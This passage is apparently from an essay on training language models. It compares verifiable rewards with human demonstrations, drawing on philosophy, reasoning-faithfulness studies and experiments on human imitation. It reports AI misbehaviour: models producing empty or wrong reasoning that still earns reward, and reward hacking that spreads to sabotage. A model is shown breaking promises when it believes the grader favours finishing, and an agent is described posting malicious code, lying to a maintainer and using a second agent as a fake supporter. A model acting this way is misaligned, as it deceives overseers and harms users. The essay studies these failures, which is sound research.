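Maintainers may disagree about where a check belongs in Dubbo, but hardly any would knowingly accept a patch written only to fool the tests. Such a patch breaks a norm of good practice. Norms differ from matters of style because people blame those who break them. A reader may be tired of stories about clockmakers without thinking the writer did anything wrong. Norms also differ from judgment because people can state them in advance. "Show your working" and "do the task, don't just satisfy its test" both fit easily into a prompt.

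A norm can be easy to state but hard to check. For example, a teacher who sees only the final answer can't tell whether a student worked it out or copied it.

### Chess for candy

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre explained where such norms come from. He calls chess and architecture "practices", meaning complex cooperative activities with their own standards of excellence. These standards partly define the activity, so someone who moves a piece while the opponent isn't looking hasn't really won at chess. Practices also have internal goods, which people can get only by taking part, such as the kind of strategic skill that chess develops. Money and fame are external goods, because people can always get them in other ways.

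MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a child who would rather have candy. The child gets some candy for playing and more for winning. As long as candy is the child's only reason to play, the child has no reason not to cheat, provided the cheating works. MacIntyre hopes the child will eventually find reasons in chess itself to play. Cheating would then deprive the child of what made the game worth playing.

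A verifiable reward is like the candy in MacIntyre's chess example, since a model can earn it by doing the task or by cheating. The comparison is imperfect, because a model doesn't have to enjoy programming to write an honest patch. It also doesn't imply that rewarding results always produces cheats, since MacIntyre's child starts out playing for candy and may still come to care about chess.

### Making R1-Zero's reasoning readable

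Mathematicians expect one another to show how they reached a result so that others can check it. R1-Zero's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read, and the summary that followed contained only the final answer, but neither fault lowered its reward.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes how the developers made the readable examples they used to start training the next model. They sampled several attempts at each problem from R1-Zero and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The developers also had DeepSeek-V3, another of their models, translate the reasoning into the question's language and write out a solution with its key steps.

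R1-Zero did the mathematics in these examples and people only changed how it read, so the examples weren't demonstrations in the strict sense. The developers mainly wanted to make the product pleasant to use. For example, the new model writes "I" more often than R1-Zero did, because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. The developers acknowledge that this style may lead people to trust the model more than they should. Readable reasoning lets people follow an argument, but they can't tell from it whether the model's answer depended on that argument.

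### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this dependence before and after RLVR. They cut a model's reasoning short after each token, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability of the answer it had originally given. Their measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is

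CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T

where T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, pₖ is the probability of that answer after k tokens, and p_T is its probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If a model gives its answer a 90% probability from the first token onwards, CIR is 0, because the reasoning made no difference. If the probability stays at 20% for three quarters of the reasoning and then jumps to 90%, CIR is about 0.21 (using natural logarithms).

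Their other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), estimates whether a reader could recover the answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues deleted the answer wherever it appeared in the reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient, since reasoning can pass it while leaving out steps.

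They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of task, mostly puzzles such as small sudokus, with 20,000 examples of each. RLVR improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, which means the model had largely settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning.

One puzzle asks for a clockwise rotation of 810 degrees, which is the same as 90 degrees, of this grid:

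```
6 6
0 6
```

The model trained only on correct answers wrote that it could swap the rows with the columns and then reverse the order of the rows. Following those steps gives 6 6 above 6 0, a rotation in the wrong direction. The correct result is 0 6 above 6 6. A Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up writing "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

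The models didn't need to reason in writing to solve many of these puzzles. Yu and colleagues also trained copies of the Qwen model to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, these copies were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than those that reasoned in writing. On the other tasks, the copies that reasoned in writing were 18 points more accurate. The empty reasoning therefore lowered accuracy little or not at all, but it still breaks the norm, because a reader will take it for an explanation of how the model reached its answer.

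These results only partly support the second premise. Each measure fell on fewer than half of the tasks, and both rose reliably where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On hard competition mathematics problems, RLVR raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Rewarding correct answers can improve a model's reasoning when it needs good reasoning to reach them.

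However, neither measure tests whether the reasoning is correct. One of the competition problems asks for the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5) and an area of 4.5. In the sample that Yu and colleagues print, the trained model instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). That triangle also has an area of 4.5, so the answer would earn the full reward even though the reasoning is wrong.

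### Two ways to restore the reasoning

Yu and colleagues then took eight tasks on which CIR and SR had both ended close to zero, and tried SFT on a few worked examples before RLVR. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the examples, so they weren't human demonstrations. The researchers had asked it for steps clear enough to teach a student. They trained the Qwen model on the reasoning but not on the final answers. These were the approximate scores at the end of RLVR:

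| Examples used first | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Even two examples made a clear difference. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples but reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets. CIR and SR also kept rising during RLVR, so this training built on what the examples had taught. That is encouraging for the fifth premise, although o3-mini's reasoning may also have taught the model how to solve the puzzles.

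For the other remedy, which needed no examples, Yu and colleagues added either CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. Rewarding one generally improved the other as well, and accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary RLVR. To check that the model wasn't raising SR by repeating the question in its reasoning, they deleted any paraphrases of the question, scored the reasoning again, and found that SR had still improved.

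The added rewards therefore fixed the measured faults, as the rival view predicts, but they didn't raise accuracy as SFT had done. GPT-4o-mini also judged whether the reasoning contained concrete steps, explicit calculations and varied wording. SFT improved all three. The added rewards did better than SFT on steps and calculations but worse on wording, which neither reward measured.

A model can also satisfy these rewards with poor reasoning. In one example, a model trained with the CIR reward had to count the swaps needed to make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It wrote that it would fill two lists "with calculations", then listed 39 numbers without calculating any of them and answered 557.

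### Doing the task as well as passing its test

A model that cheats on a test hasn't done the task, whereas one that writes empty reasoning may still solve the puzzle. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat in the company's own training environments also misbehaved in situations unlike those environments. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that reward hacking can lead models to sabotage research.

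Cheating during training worsens a model's other behavior less when developers tell it that cheating is acceptable there, though this doesn't always prevent the problem. The model cheats either way, but with permission it isn't going against the developer's wishes. This suggests that much of what spreads to other behavior is disregard for those wishes, not just the habit of cheating.

Reward hacking differs from reward-seeking, which Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines as reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. In a well-known video game experiment, a program collected points by steering a boat in circles. This was reward hacking, but the program had no concept of a reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking it, if it notices a way to cheat, concludes that a grader would probably catch it, and does the task properly. Meinke says such a model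 behaves as intended, "but not really for the right reasons".

Test results alone can't reveal this difference, because a reward-seeking model and a model that follows the developer's intentions act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while company leaders want honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Any difference in how the two copies behave shows how much their behavior depends on what they believe about the grader.

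Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a long run of reinforcement learning. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. It broke the promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
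|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Anyone who tested it only under that condition would have thought it more honest than the early version.

The same trend appeared with preferences with no moral weight, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents set users against developers without involving the grader, the results changed much less during training. Højmark and colleagues also applied their method to versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points,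 compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These findings support the second premise for the norm of doing the task, at least for training without safety measures. The experiment used versions of o3 that OpenAI didn't release. The trend also varied between tests, and one training run can't show how common it is elsewhere.

Penalising the cheating that a monitor detects may teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Hu and colleagues instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a designated set of its parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this also removed cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, and the model still learned the task. They tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

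### Christiano's warning about high scores

Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Paul Christiano, who led the early work on training models from human feedback, and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called this kind of training a temporary fix. In Field's paraphrase, it gives AI an incentive to score highly on a task and doesn't teach it to genuinely help people. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

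One of Christiano's examples was a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute tested. It posted malicious code to a software project, lied to the maintainer, and had a second agent pose as a user who supported the change. Open-source contributors would consider this a serious breach of their norms. The incident alone doesn't show that training on scores caused the behavior.

Christiano's warning conflates what training rewards with what a model learns to pursue. Every reward is a score of some kind, but Højmark and colleagues point out that a policy can reliably earn rewards without representing a grader. A model rewarded for useful answers might learn to give useful answers. A year before the lectures, evhub (2025) called most current models "pretty well aligned", despite serious worries about future ones, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a document first written for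 colleagues at Anthropic. The o3 results are harder to reconcile with this objection to Christiano, because they show a model's behavior depending more on the grader as training went on.

According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

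### Learning the norm or only behavior that fits it

Demonstrations can show a model what to do when the task and the test conflict, even if the verifier penalises that behaviour. In the shop example, sales on days 0 to 3 add up to 100. Suppose someone mistypes the test so that it requires 110. A conscientious programmer would leave the correct function alone and report that the test is wrong. The verifier would give this reply a 0, but SFT on it would make such replies more likely.

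But the model might learn from that reply to respect the task whoever is grading, or only to report arithmetic mistakes in tests. It might also learn that graders like such reports. The demonstration fits all three lessons equally well, and more demonstrations don't distinguish between them if the grader would have approved of every one. Demonstrations can also teach the opposite norm, as they could in Damani and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, where o4-mini cheated in a tenth of the examples it produced.

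Yu and colleagues' experiments don't answer the question either, because they measured the benefit of SFT on the same eight kinds of puzzle as the examples. The model may have learned how to write about those puzzles rather than a general habit of showing its work. Højmark and colleagues' method could be a better test. A developer could train one model on human demonstrations and another with RLVR, give copies of each opposite beliefs about the grader, and compare how much the belief changes each model's behavior. If the model trained on demonstrations kept its promises whatever it believed about the grader, that would be good evidence that it had learned the norm.

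Applying a norm to others is another sign of having learned it. Children do this when they protest that someone has skipped a step they learned by copying an adult. A developer could look for this sign by asking a model to review other models' patches, including some that pass the tests by cheating. The developer would also have to check the model's own patches, since a model can learn to criticise cheating and still cheat.

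## What people learn from watching an expert that results alone do not show

The third premise, that demonstrations convey the qualities a check leaves out, is easier to test on people than on language models because a researcher can control what each learner sees. Some learners get only a finished object, while others watch someone make it or have a teacher beside them. If watching conveys something the object alone doesn't, the learners who watched should do better.

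Most demonstrations for language models show only finished work, such as merged patches. Supervised fine-tuning would resemble watching an expert only if the model trained on a record of the whole working session. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives the model neither the finished work nor such a record, and only scores the model's own attempts.

### Fishing nets with a hidden order

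One experiment had conditions close to all three. Derex, Godelle and Raymond (2012), in *Social Learners Require Process Information to Outperform Individual Learners*, asked 120 people to build fishing nets in a computer game. Players laid ropes of three thicknesses on a grid and tied knots, and a program scored each net by the fish it caught. Everyone had 15 trials and could see the scores of the other four people in their group. A third of the groups saw only these scores, another third could also see pictures of each other's nets, and the rest could replay how each net was built.

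The order in which players built a net affected how many fish it caught, but that order wasn't visible in the finished net. Players had to knot two crossing ropes before laying another, and lay thick ropes before thin ones. If they broke either rule, a net that looked identical would catch fewer fish on average.

Players who could replay how nets were built earned higher total scores than players in either of the other conditions. Those who saw pictures did not do significantly better than those who saw only scores. With only eight groups in each condition, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the pictures. The advantage of replays over pictures was less certain for each player's best single net (p = 0.09).

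Derex and colleagues mention a real case, the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland. An epidemic in 1820 killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and arrows, and fishing spears called leisters. The survivors remembered these tools but went without them for more than 40 years because they didn't know how to build them. The case doesn't fully separate the effect of losing the experts from that of losing the objects, though, because people customarily buried such objects with their owners, and the survivors soon had few examples left to study.

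### Paper aeroplanes, baskets and clay

Other researchers use transmission chains, in which each person learns from earlier members and then passes something on to later ones. Caldwell and Millen (2009), in *Social Learning Mechanisms and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, organised 700 people into 70 small groups that made paper aeroplanes. Depending on the group, newcomers could watch others fold, receive instruction, or see only the earlier planes and their results. The planes improved along the chain in all three conditions, so seeing the earlier planes and their results was enough for this task, where the folds are visible in the finished plane and most people have made one before.

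Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, used a less familiar task. People had five minutes to make a basket from materials such as newspaper, string, bubble wrap and drinking straws, then used it to carry as much rice as possible over five metres. They worked in chains of six, with ten chains in each of three conditions. In the first, learners examined earlier baskets and heard how much rice each had carried. In the second, they watched people build but didn't hear the results. In the third, they could talk to people who had already built and tested a basket, but couldn't watch anyone building. Ten more people worked alone and made six baskets each.

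The baskets carried more and more rice in every condition, including among the people who worked alone, and the rate of improvement didn't differ significantly. But leaving out the first basket in each set of six, the number that broke did differ:

| How people learned | Broken baskets out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Alone | 15 |
| From earlier baskets | 14 |
| By watching | 10 |
| By talking to a teacher | 1 |

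Of the qualities measured in these experiments, sturdiness comes closest to one that the instructions left out. They asked for a basket that would carry a lot of rice, and teaching made no clear difference to how much the baskets carried. Sturdiness and carrying capacity overlap, however, since a basket that breaks may drop its rice. Zwirner and Thornton suggest that teachers could describe weaknesses that a person discovers only by using a basket. If so, people learned more about sturdiness from conversation than from seeing a finished basket or watching someone make one.

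In an experiment that Wasielewski published in 2014, groups built devices from clay and reeds to support weights. Groups that could watch others build improved over time, while groups that saw only finished devices did not. This result differed from those of the aeroplane and basket experiments. Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson (2017) note in *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* that a device's internal structure was not always visible, so learners couldn't always work out how it stood up.

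But Zwirner and Thornton point out that in the clay experiment, nobody told the people who saw only finished devices how well each one had performed. They may have failed only because they couldn't tell which devices to copy. In the basket experiment, learners knew how much rice each basket had carried, and they changed more of the materials after a poor result. So the clay experiment doesn't show that watching is essential, since seeing the finished devices with their scores might have been enough.

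### When a teacher adds more than watching

Making a stone tool is harder to work out from the product. The maker strikes a stone core with a hammerstone to break off a sharp flake, and the result depends on the angle of the core's edge and exactly where the blow lands. Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, passed this skill along chains of students, 184 in all, starting from trained experimenters. Every learner had a core and a hammerstone to practise with, and five minutes to learn. The five conditions gave them progressively more help:

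- They saw only the flakes their tutor had made.
- They also watched the tutor, who couldn't interact with them.
- The tutor could slow down, turn to give a clear view and adjust the learner's grip.
- The tutor and learner could also use gestures.
- They could also speak.

Learners then made as many good flakes as they could from a new core. The researchers weighed, measured and rated more than 6,000 pieces of flint. These are their estimates for the first learner in each chain:

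| Condition | Total quality of flakes | Share of flakes that were usable | Chance that a blow made a usable flake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flakes only | 13.0 | 55% | 3% |
| Watching | 15.7 | 58% | 4% |
| Slowing down and adjusting grip | 15.4 | 72% | 6% |
| Gestures | 19.8 | 72% | 7% |
| Speech | 23.6 | 73% | 10% |

People who watched flakes being made did little or no better than people who saw only the finished flakes, even though a finished flake reveals little about how to make one. Morgan and colleagues suggest that the strike is too quick for an observer to see the angle and the point of contact. A teacher can point these out, and terms such as "platform angle" give the learner something to look for. But words alone may not be enough. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, found that people taught by speech alone made worse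 tools than people taught by gesture alone or by both.

Even the benefit of the spoken lessons soon faded. By the fifth person in the chain, performance was similar in all the conditions, and what people told each other had become less accurate. Five minutes is also very short for a skill that traditional toolmakers learn over several years. Morgan and colleagues accept that with more time to learn, watching might help more, and the conditions might even converge.

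Caldwell and colleagues compared easy and hard tasks directly by having 115 students learn knots. All of them received a finished knot and a picture of it. Some also got a booklet of pictures showing each step, and others got the booklet and a teacher. The teachers were classmates who had just learned the knot themselves. They could demonstrate with their own string and comment, but couldn't touch the learner's. These were the average scores, where 5 means a correct knot and 1 means that no part was right:

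| Help | Carrick bend | Improved clinch | Purcell prusik loop | Trucker's hitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished knot | 4.78 | 5.00 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| Finished knot and steps | 5.00 | 4.85 | 2.00 | 4.33 |
| Finished knot, steps and teacher | 5.00 | 4.80 | 4.60 | 5.00 |

Learners could tie the two easy knots from the finished knot alone. For the hard ones, step-by-step pictures didn't help significantly overall, but having a teacher made a large difference. Caldwell and colleagues didn't record the lessons, but they think the teachers helped by responding to learners' mistakes. The teachers also tied the knot in front of the learner, so live demonstration may account for some of the benefit.

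These experiments support the third premise only in cases where the product doesn't reveal how to make it, and there seeing the process can help. The flint and knot results indicate that even a record of the process may not be enough if the learner can't tell which parts matter.

### What a patch reveals

Finished text hides what is needed to reproduce it less often than a finished flint tool does. A model can reproduce a patch from its characters, which are all visible. Variable names, the size of the change and the order in which the bank's code locks accounts are also visible in the patch, like the folds in a paper aeroplane. A finished demonstration conveys these qualities well, so the premise is strong for style and for the norms that show up in the code.

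A patch that merges the shop's delivery and return charges is a weaker guide to the programmer's judgment, because it leaves out the facts about the courier that justified the change. A recording of the session would at least show the programmer opening the courier's price list. The model still might not understand why that mattered, and the same was true of people watching someone use a hammerstone.

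### Children copy steps that do nothing

People who watch an expert may also copy too much. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) showed 12 young chimpanzees how to get food out of a box. The demonstrator pushed a tool through a hole in the top, where it only hit a barrier, and then used it to pull the food out through a door at the front. One version of the box was opaque, and the other was clear so that an observer could see the tool hit the barrier.

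The chimpanzees copied the useless step, putting the tool into the top hole, mainly when they couldn't see that it was useless. Those that started with the opaque box used the top hole for a median of 59% of their insertions, which fell to 6% when they moved on to the clear box. Those that started with the clear box had a median of 0%, and mostly kept ignoring the top hole when they got the opaque one.

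Sixteen children aged three and four copied it with both boxes. In a pilot study, children had said the game was about copying. So in the main experiment, the experimenter told the children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, a sticker, and left the room.

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named children's tendency to copy an adult's unnecessary actions and tried hard to stop it. They trained children aged three to five to spot "silly" actions, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised them for correct answers. An adult then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, again adding a useless step. The children performed that step far more often than children who had not seen the adult do it. Those who had done best in training copied it as much as the others.

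The children kept copying when they thought the experiment was over and a hurried adult asked them to check whether the turtle was back inside. The rate of copying did not fall significantly for two of the three objects. In another experiment, the adult warned children beforehand that one of the actions might be silly and told them to leave it out, but this made no significant difference.

Even so, the children didn't copy every detail. When the adult turned a metal basket by an awkward handle, 78% of the children who copied the useless turn found an easier way to do it.

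Much younger children are also selective about technique. In a 2002 experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 14-month-old infants watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Later, 69% of the infants used their own heads if her hands had been free, but only 21% did if she had been holding a blanket around herself. The usual interpretation, called rational imitation, is that infants work out that an adult with free hands must have had a reason to use her head, while an adult with full hands had no choice. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* reports that chimpanzees showed the same pattern. Some psychologists have proposed simpler explanations, such as the blanket distracting infants from the unusual action.

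Programmers also work under constraints. Someone may copy a function into a second file because a release is due that afternoon and nobody is allowed to change the shared library. If the training data contains the patch but not these constraints, SFT raises the probability of duplicating functions just as it would if the programmer had thought duplication was best. To take constraints into account, as the infants appear to do, a model would need a record of them as well as the action.

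### A mistaken belief or a rule

One of the two main explanations for why children copy useless steps is causal. Lyons and colleagues propose that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on an unfamiliar object as necessary to make it work. This is usually a sensible way to learn about devices whose workings are hidden, but it leaves children with a false belief when the adult does something pointless. This explanation would account for why praise and warnings didn't stop children from copying.

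On the normative explanation described by Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), children think the step is part of how one ought to do the task, so they expect everyone to include it and see leaving it out as a mistake. This fits well with children's protests when someone else skips a step, which a belief about how a box works would not fully explain on its own.

Each side has some evidence that is hard to explain. *The hidden structure of overimitation* used unfamiliar objects, but *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* describes an experiment with familiar ones, where children should have easily seen which actions were necessary. Even so, 62% copied a useless action at least once, and older children did so more. Children who had copied an action later rated it as more irrational than those who hadn't, so they don't seem to have thought it was needed. But *Social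 Learning in the Real-World* reports high rates of copying among children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment and had no interaction with the person they copied. This is harder to explain by a wish to please or join in, though people may still follow a norm when nobody is watching.

The explanations are compatible, since a child may copy one step because of a false belief about the box and another because that is how people do it. The reason for copying affects what the child has learned from the demonstration. A child with a false belief should drop the step after learning how the box works, but one who has learned a norm may keep the step while knowing it does nothing, as a programmer follows a project's naming scheme that no test checks.

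SFT copies as uncritically as a child who over-imitates, but a model can learn from thousands of programmers, which gives it an advantage over a child who watches a single adult. The model learns to give little probability to each programmer's individual quirks and much more to habits that nearly all of them share, whether or not those habits serve a purpose.

### Manioc and benefits that take years to appear

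*Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* describes how copying everything may be worthwhile despite its drawbacks, because it lets people acquire practices whose purpose they can't see. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the best-known example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter manioc is a root that can release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it to separate the solids from the liquid. They then boil the liquid and leave the solids for about two more days before baking them.

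Simpler ways of cooking cassava can remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, yet leave enough cyanide to harm people over many years. Henrich imagines a woman who tries dropping the later steps of the traditional process. She saves a lot of work and her family seems fine. If someone falls ill years later, she has little reason to blame the missing steps. She would therefore do better to copy her elders than to trust her own results.

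Her experiment is like training on a verifier that checks too soon. Suppose a learner gets a reward of 1 for a meal that makes nobody sick that evening, minus a small penalty for each hour of work. It will learn to skip the extra steps. Similarly, a programmer may put care into an abstraction that helps only when somebody changes the program two years later. Human-written patches can show that habit even if the test suite never rewards it.

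The example has several weaknesses as evidence for copying:

- Henrich's woman is hypothetical. The practice is plainly useful, but that doesn't tell us how girls learn it. Their mothers may explain that the root is poisonous, which would make this a case of teaching and not of blind copying.
- Henrich also points out that the Portuguese took manioc to Africa without the Amazonian methods, and that cyanide poisoning is still a problem there. But many African communities have effective methods of their own, such as soaking and fermenting the root. Outbreaks of konzo, a paralysis linked to poorly processed manioc, have often followed drought or war, when hungry people cut the processing short. Those people may have known the right steps and been unable to afford the time.
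- Copying preserves harmful customs as faithfully as useful ones. Something else has to favour the useful ones, such as people noticing over generations which households stay healthy.

A set of human patches used as demonstrations is only as good as the process that selected the habits in it. Code that a project has maintained for ten years has been through some selection of this kind, unlike a competition program that nobody opened again.

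### What an apprentice gets besides examples

SFT gives a model a collection of an expert's work, and an apprentice gets much more than that. The comparison with apprenticeship is still appealing because, in Polanyi's view, apprentices absorb rules the master can't state.

The anthropologist Jean Lave and the educational theorist Etienne Wenger studied several kinds of apprenticeship in *Situated Learning* (1991). Apprentice tailors in Liberia, for example, began with finishing touches such as buttons and hems, then sewed garments together, and learned to cut the cloth last. They therefore did useful work from the start and had handled many finished garments before cutting one, the step where a mistake wastes the most cloth. Lave and Wenger found little formal teaching in such cases. In their view, people learn by gradually taking a larger part in the real work of a community, a process they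 call legitimate peripheral participation.

They also describe an apprenticeship that worked badly. Some supermarkets put apprentice butchers at the wrapping machines, out of sight of the experienced meat cutters. These apprentices handled plenty of finished cuts but had little chance to learn how to make them.

Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman adapted apprenticeship to school subjects in *Cognitive Apprenticeship* (1989). They noticed that an apprentice tailor can see most of what the master does, whereas most of the work in reading, writing and mathematics happens in the head. Teachers therefore have to say what they are thinking as they work. In one of their examples, the mathematician Alan Schoenfeld let students bring him unfamiliar problems and worked on them in class, so that they saw his false starts and how he recovered from them.

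In their account, the teacher then watches the students try, gives hints and corrections, and helps them less as they improve. Students also explain their reasoning and compare it with the expert's. The tasks become harder and more varied over time.

A dataset of finished patches contains only a little of this:

| Part of an apprenticeship | Found in a dataset of finished patches? |
|---|---|
| Examples of good work | Yes, often thousands |
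| The expert at work, including false starts | No |
| The expert's commentary | Only what programmers wrote in comments and notes on the change |
| Tasks graded from easy to hard | Not usually, but a developer can sort them |
| Coaching during an attempt | No |
| Correction of the learner's own mistakes | No |
| A growing part in real work | No |

SFT on finished patches therefore puts a model closer to the position of the butchers at the wrapping machines than to that of the tailors. What this training lacks, especially someone who responds to the learner, made the most difference in the flint and knot experiments. The comparison shouldn't make us too pessimistic, because a language model has read an enormous amount of text, including textbooks and programmers' discussions, before it sees its first demonstration, whereas a person who had never held a hammerstone had no such preparation.

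RLVR lets the model practise and gives it crude feedback on whether each attempt passed, but a score doesn't show what was wrong with an attempt. Combining SFT with RLVR gives the model good examples and plenty of practice, but still no comments on its own attempts.

Developers could collect richer demonstrations by recording programmers at work, asking them to explain their choices, and including examples written to teach as well as ones written to get a job done. Tutors in the flint experiment raised the share of usable flakes just by slowing down, giving a clear view and adjusting the learner's grip. Yu and colleagues' worked puzzles were written to teach, although by a model.

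Code reviews are another good source, because many projects keep the original patch, the reviewer's objection and the revised patch together. These records give a model examples of experts correcting other people's work. But the mistakes in them are made by human programmers, and the model's own may be different. If the model's mistakes aren't corrected, a small early one can lead it into situations that no demonstration covers, where it is likely to make more.

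## What a model can learn by copying demonstrations

The fourth premise is that a model can learn the qualities that verifiable rewards leave out from demonstrations. Finished patches contain a programmer's choices but not the reasons behind them, so a model can learn the reasons only as far as the choices reveal them.

### What five small patches give away

Suppose only 10% of the patches that pass a typical bug's tests are small, and a programmer fixes five bugs with a small patch each time. Someone choosing at random among passing patches would do this once in 100,000 times (0.1⁵), while someone who wanted small patches would do it nearly every time. An observer who first thought that one programmer in a hundred cares about patch size should now put the odds that this one does at about 1,000 to 1.

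The tests provide none of this evidence, because they pass large patches too. The programmer's patches are informative because the programmer turned down many alternatives that would also have passed the tests.

But the calculation rules out only chance. The programmer might have written the same five patches to avoid touching unfamiliar code, or because there was no time to do more. If all five bugs were in unfamiliar code and came up just before a release, the three explanations predict the patches equally well, and more patches from the same conditions wouldn't help. Only a differently chosen case can separate them:

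| Next bug | Wants small changes | Avoids unfamiliar code | Was short of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar code, no deadline | Small patch | Small patch | Any size |
| Familiar code, deadline | Small patch | Any size | Small patch |
| Familiar code, no deadline | Small patch | Any size | Any size |

If an explanation allows patches of any size, the chance of a small one is 10%. A single small patch in familiar code with no deadline therefore multiplies the odds that the programmer prefers small changes, relative to either alternative explanation, by ten. The infants saw similar evidence when the adult switched on a lamp with her forehead while her hands were free, since occupied hands could not explain her choice.

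SFT raises the probability of small patches under the conditions the training data cover, without explicitly weighing explanations. How the model behaves under other conditions depends on its earlier training and on which features of the cases it learned to associate with small patches.

### Many goals fit the same behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function someone is maximising from their behavior. Ng and Russell found in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that a large set of reward functions usually fits. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because no other behavior would earn more. They suggested picking the reward that most clearly separates the observed behavior from the alternatives. That rules out the zero reward, but it wouldn't tell us whether the programmer likes small patches or dislikes unfamiliar code.

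More varied cases can also help. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study demonstrators who act somewhat randomly but choose better actions more often. If such a demonstrator pursues the same goal in sufficiently different environments, their behavior determines the reward function up to a constant.

Inferring a person's goals from demonstrations requires an assumption about how the person turns goals into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat that process as unknown. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward into behavior and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. For example, a programmer who writes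 small patches may like them and be good at producing them, or may like large patches but always do the opposite of what would produce them. Both descriptions predict a small patch for every bug, so watching the programmer fix more bugs can't show which is right.

Choosing the simplest description of a person's goal and planner doesn't identify the right one, because reversing both adds almost nothing to the description's length. Some absurd descriptions are even simpler than the sensible one, such as one in which the person's only goal is to do exactly what they did. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about people that can't be learned from behavior alone. People seem to share such assumptions, because they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

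A language model has probably learned many of these assumptions from its pretraining text. It can therefore guess the programmers' goals sensibly despite the theorem, though the guess depends partly on that text. The model has to separate the programmers' goals from their mistakes if developers want it to handle unfamiliar cases or make fewer mistakes than the programmers did, but not if they only want it to do what the programmers did in similar cases.

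### Braking because the brake light is on

A model can also misidentify what the expert was responding to. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera's view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded driver's actions very well. On the road, nothing turns the light on until the network brakes, so the network doesn't stop for a pedestrian, whereas one that can't see the dashboard drives well.

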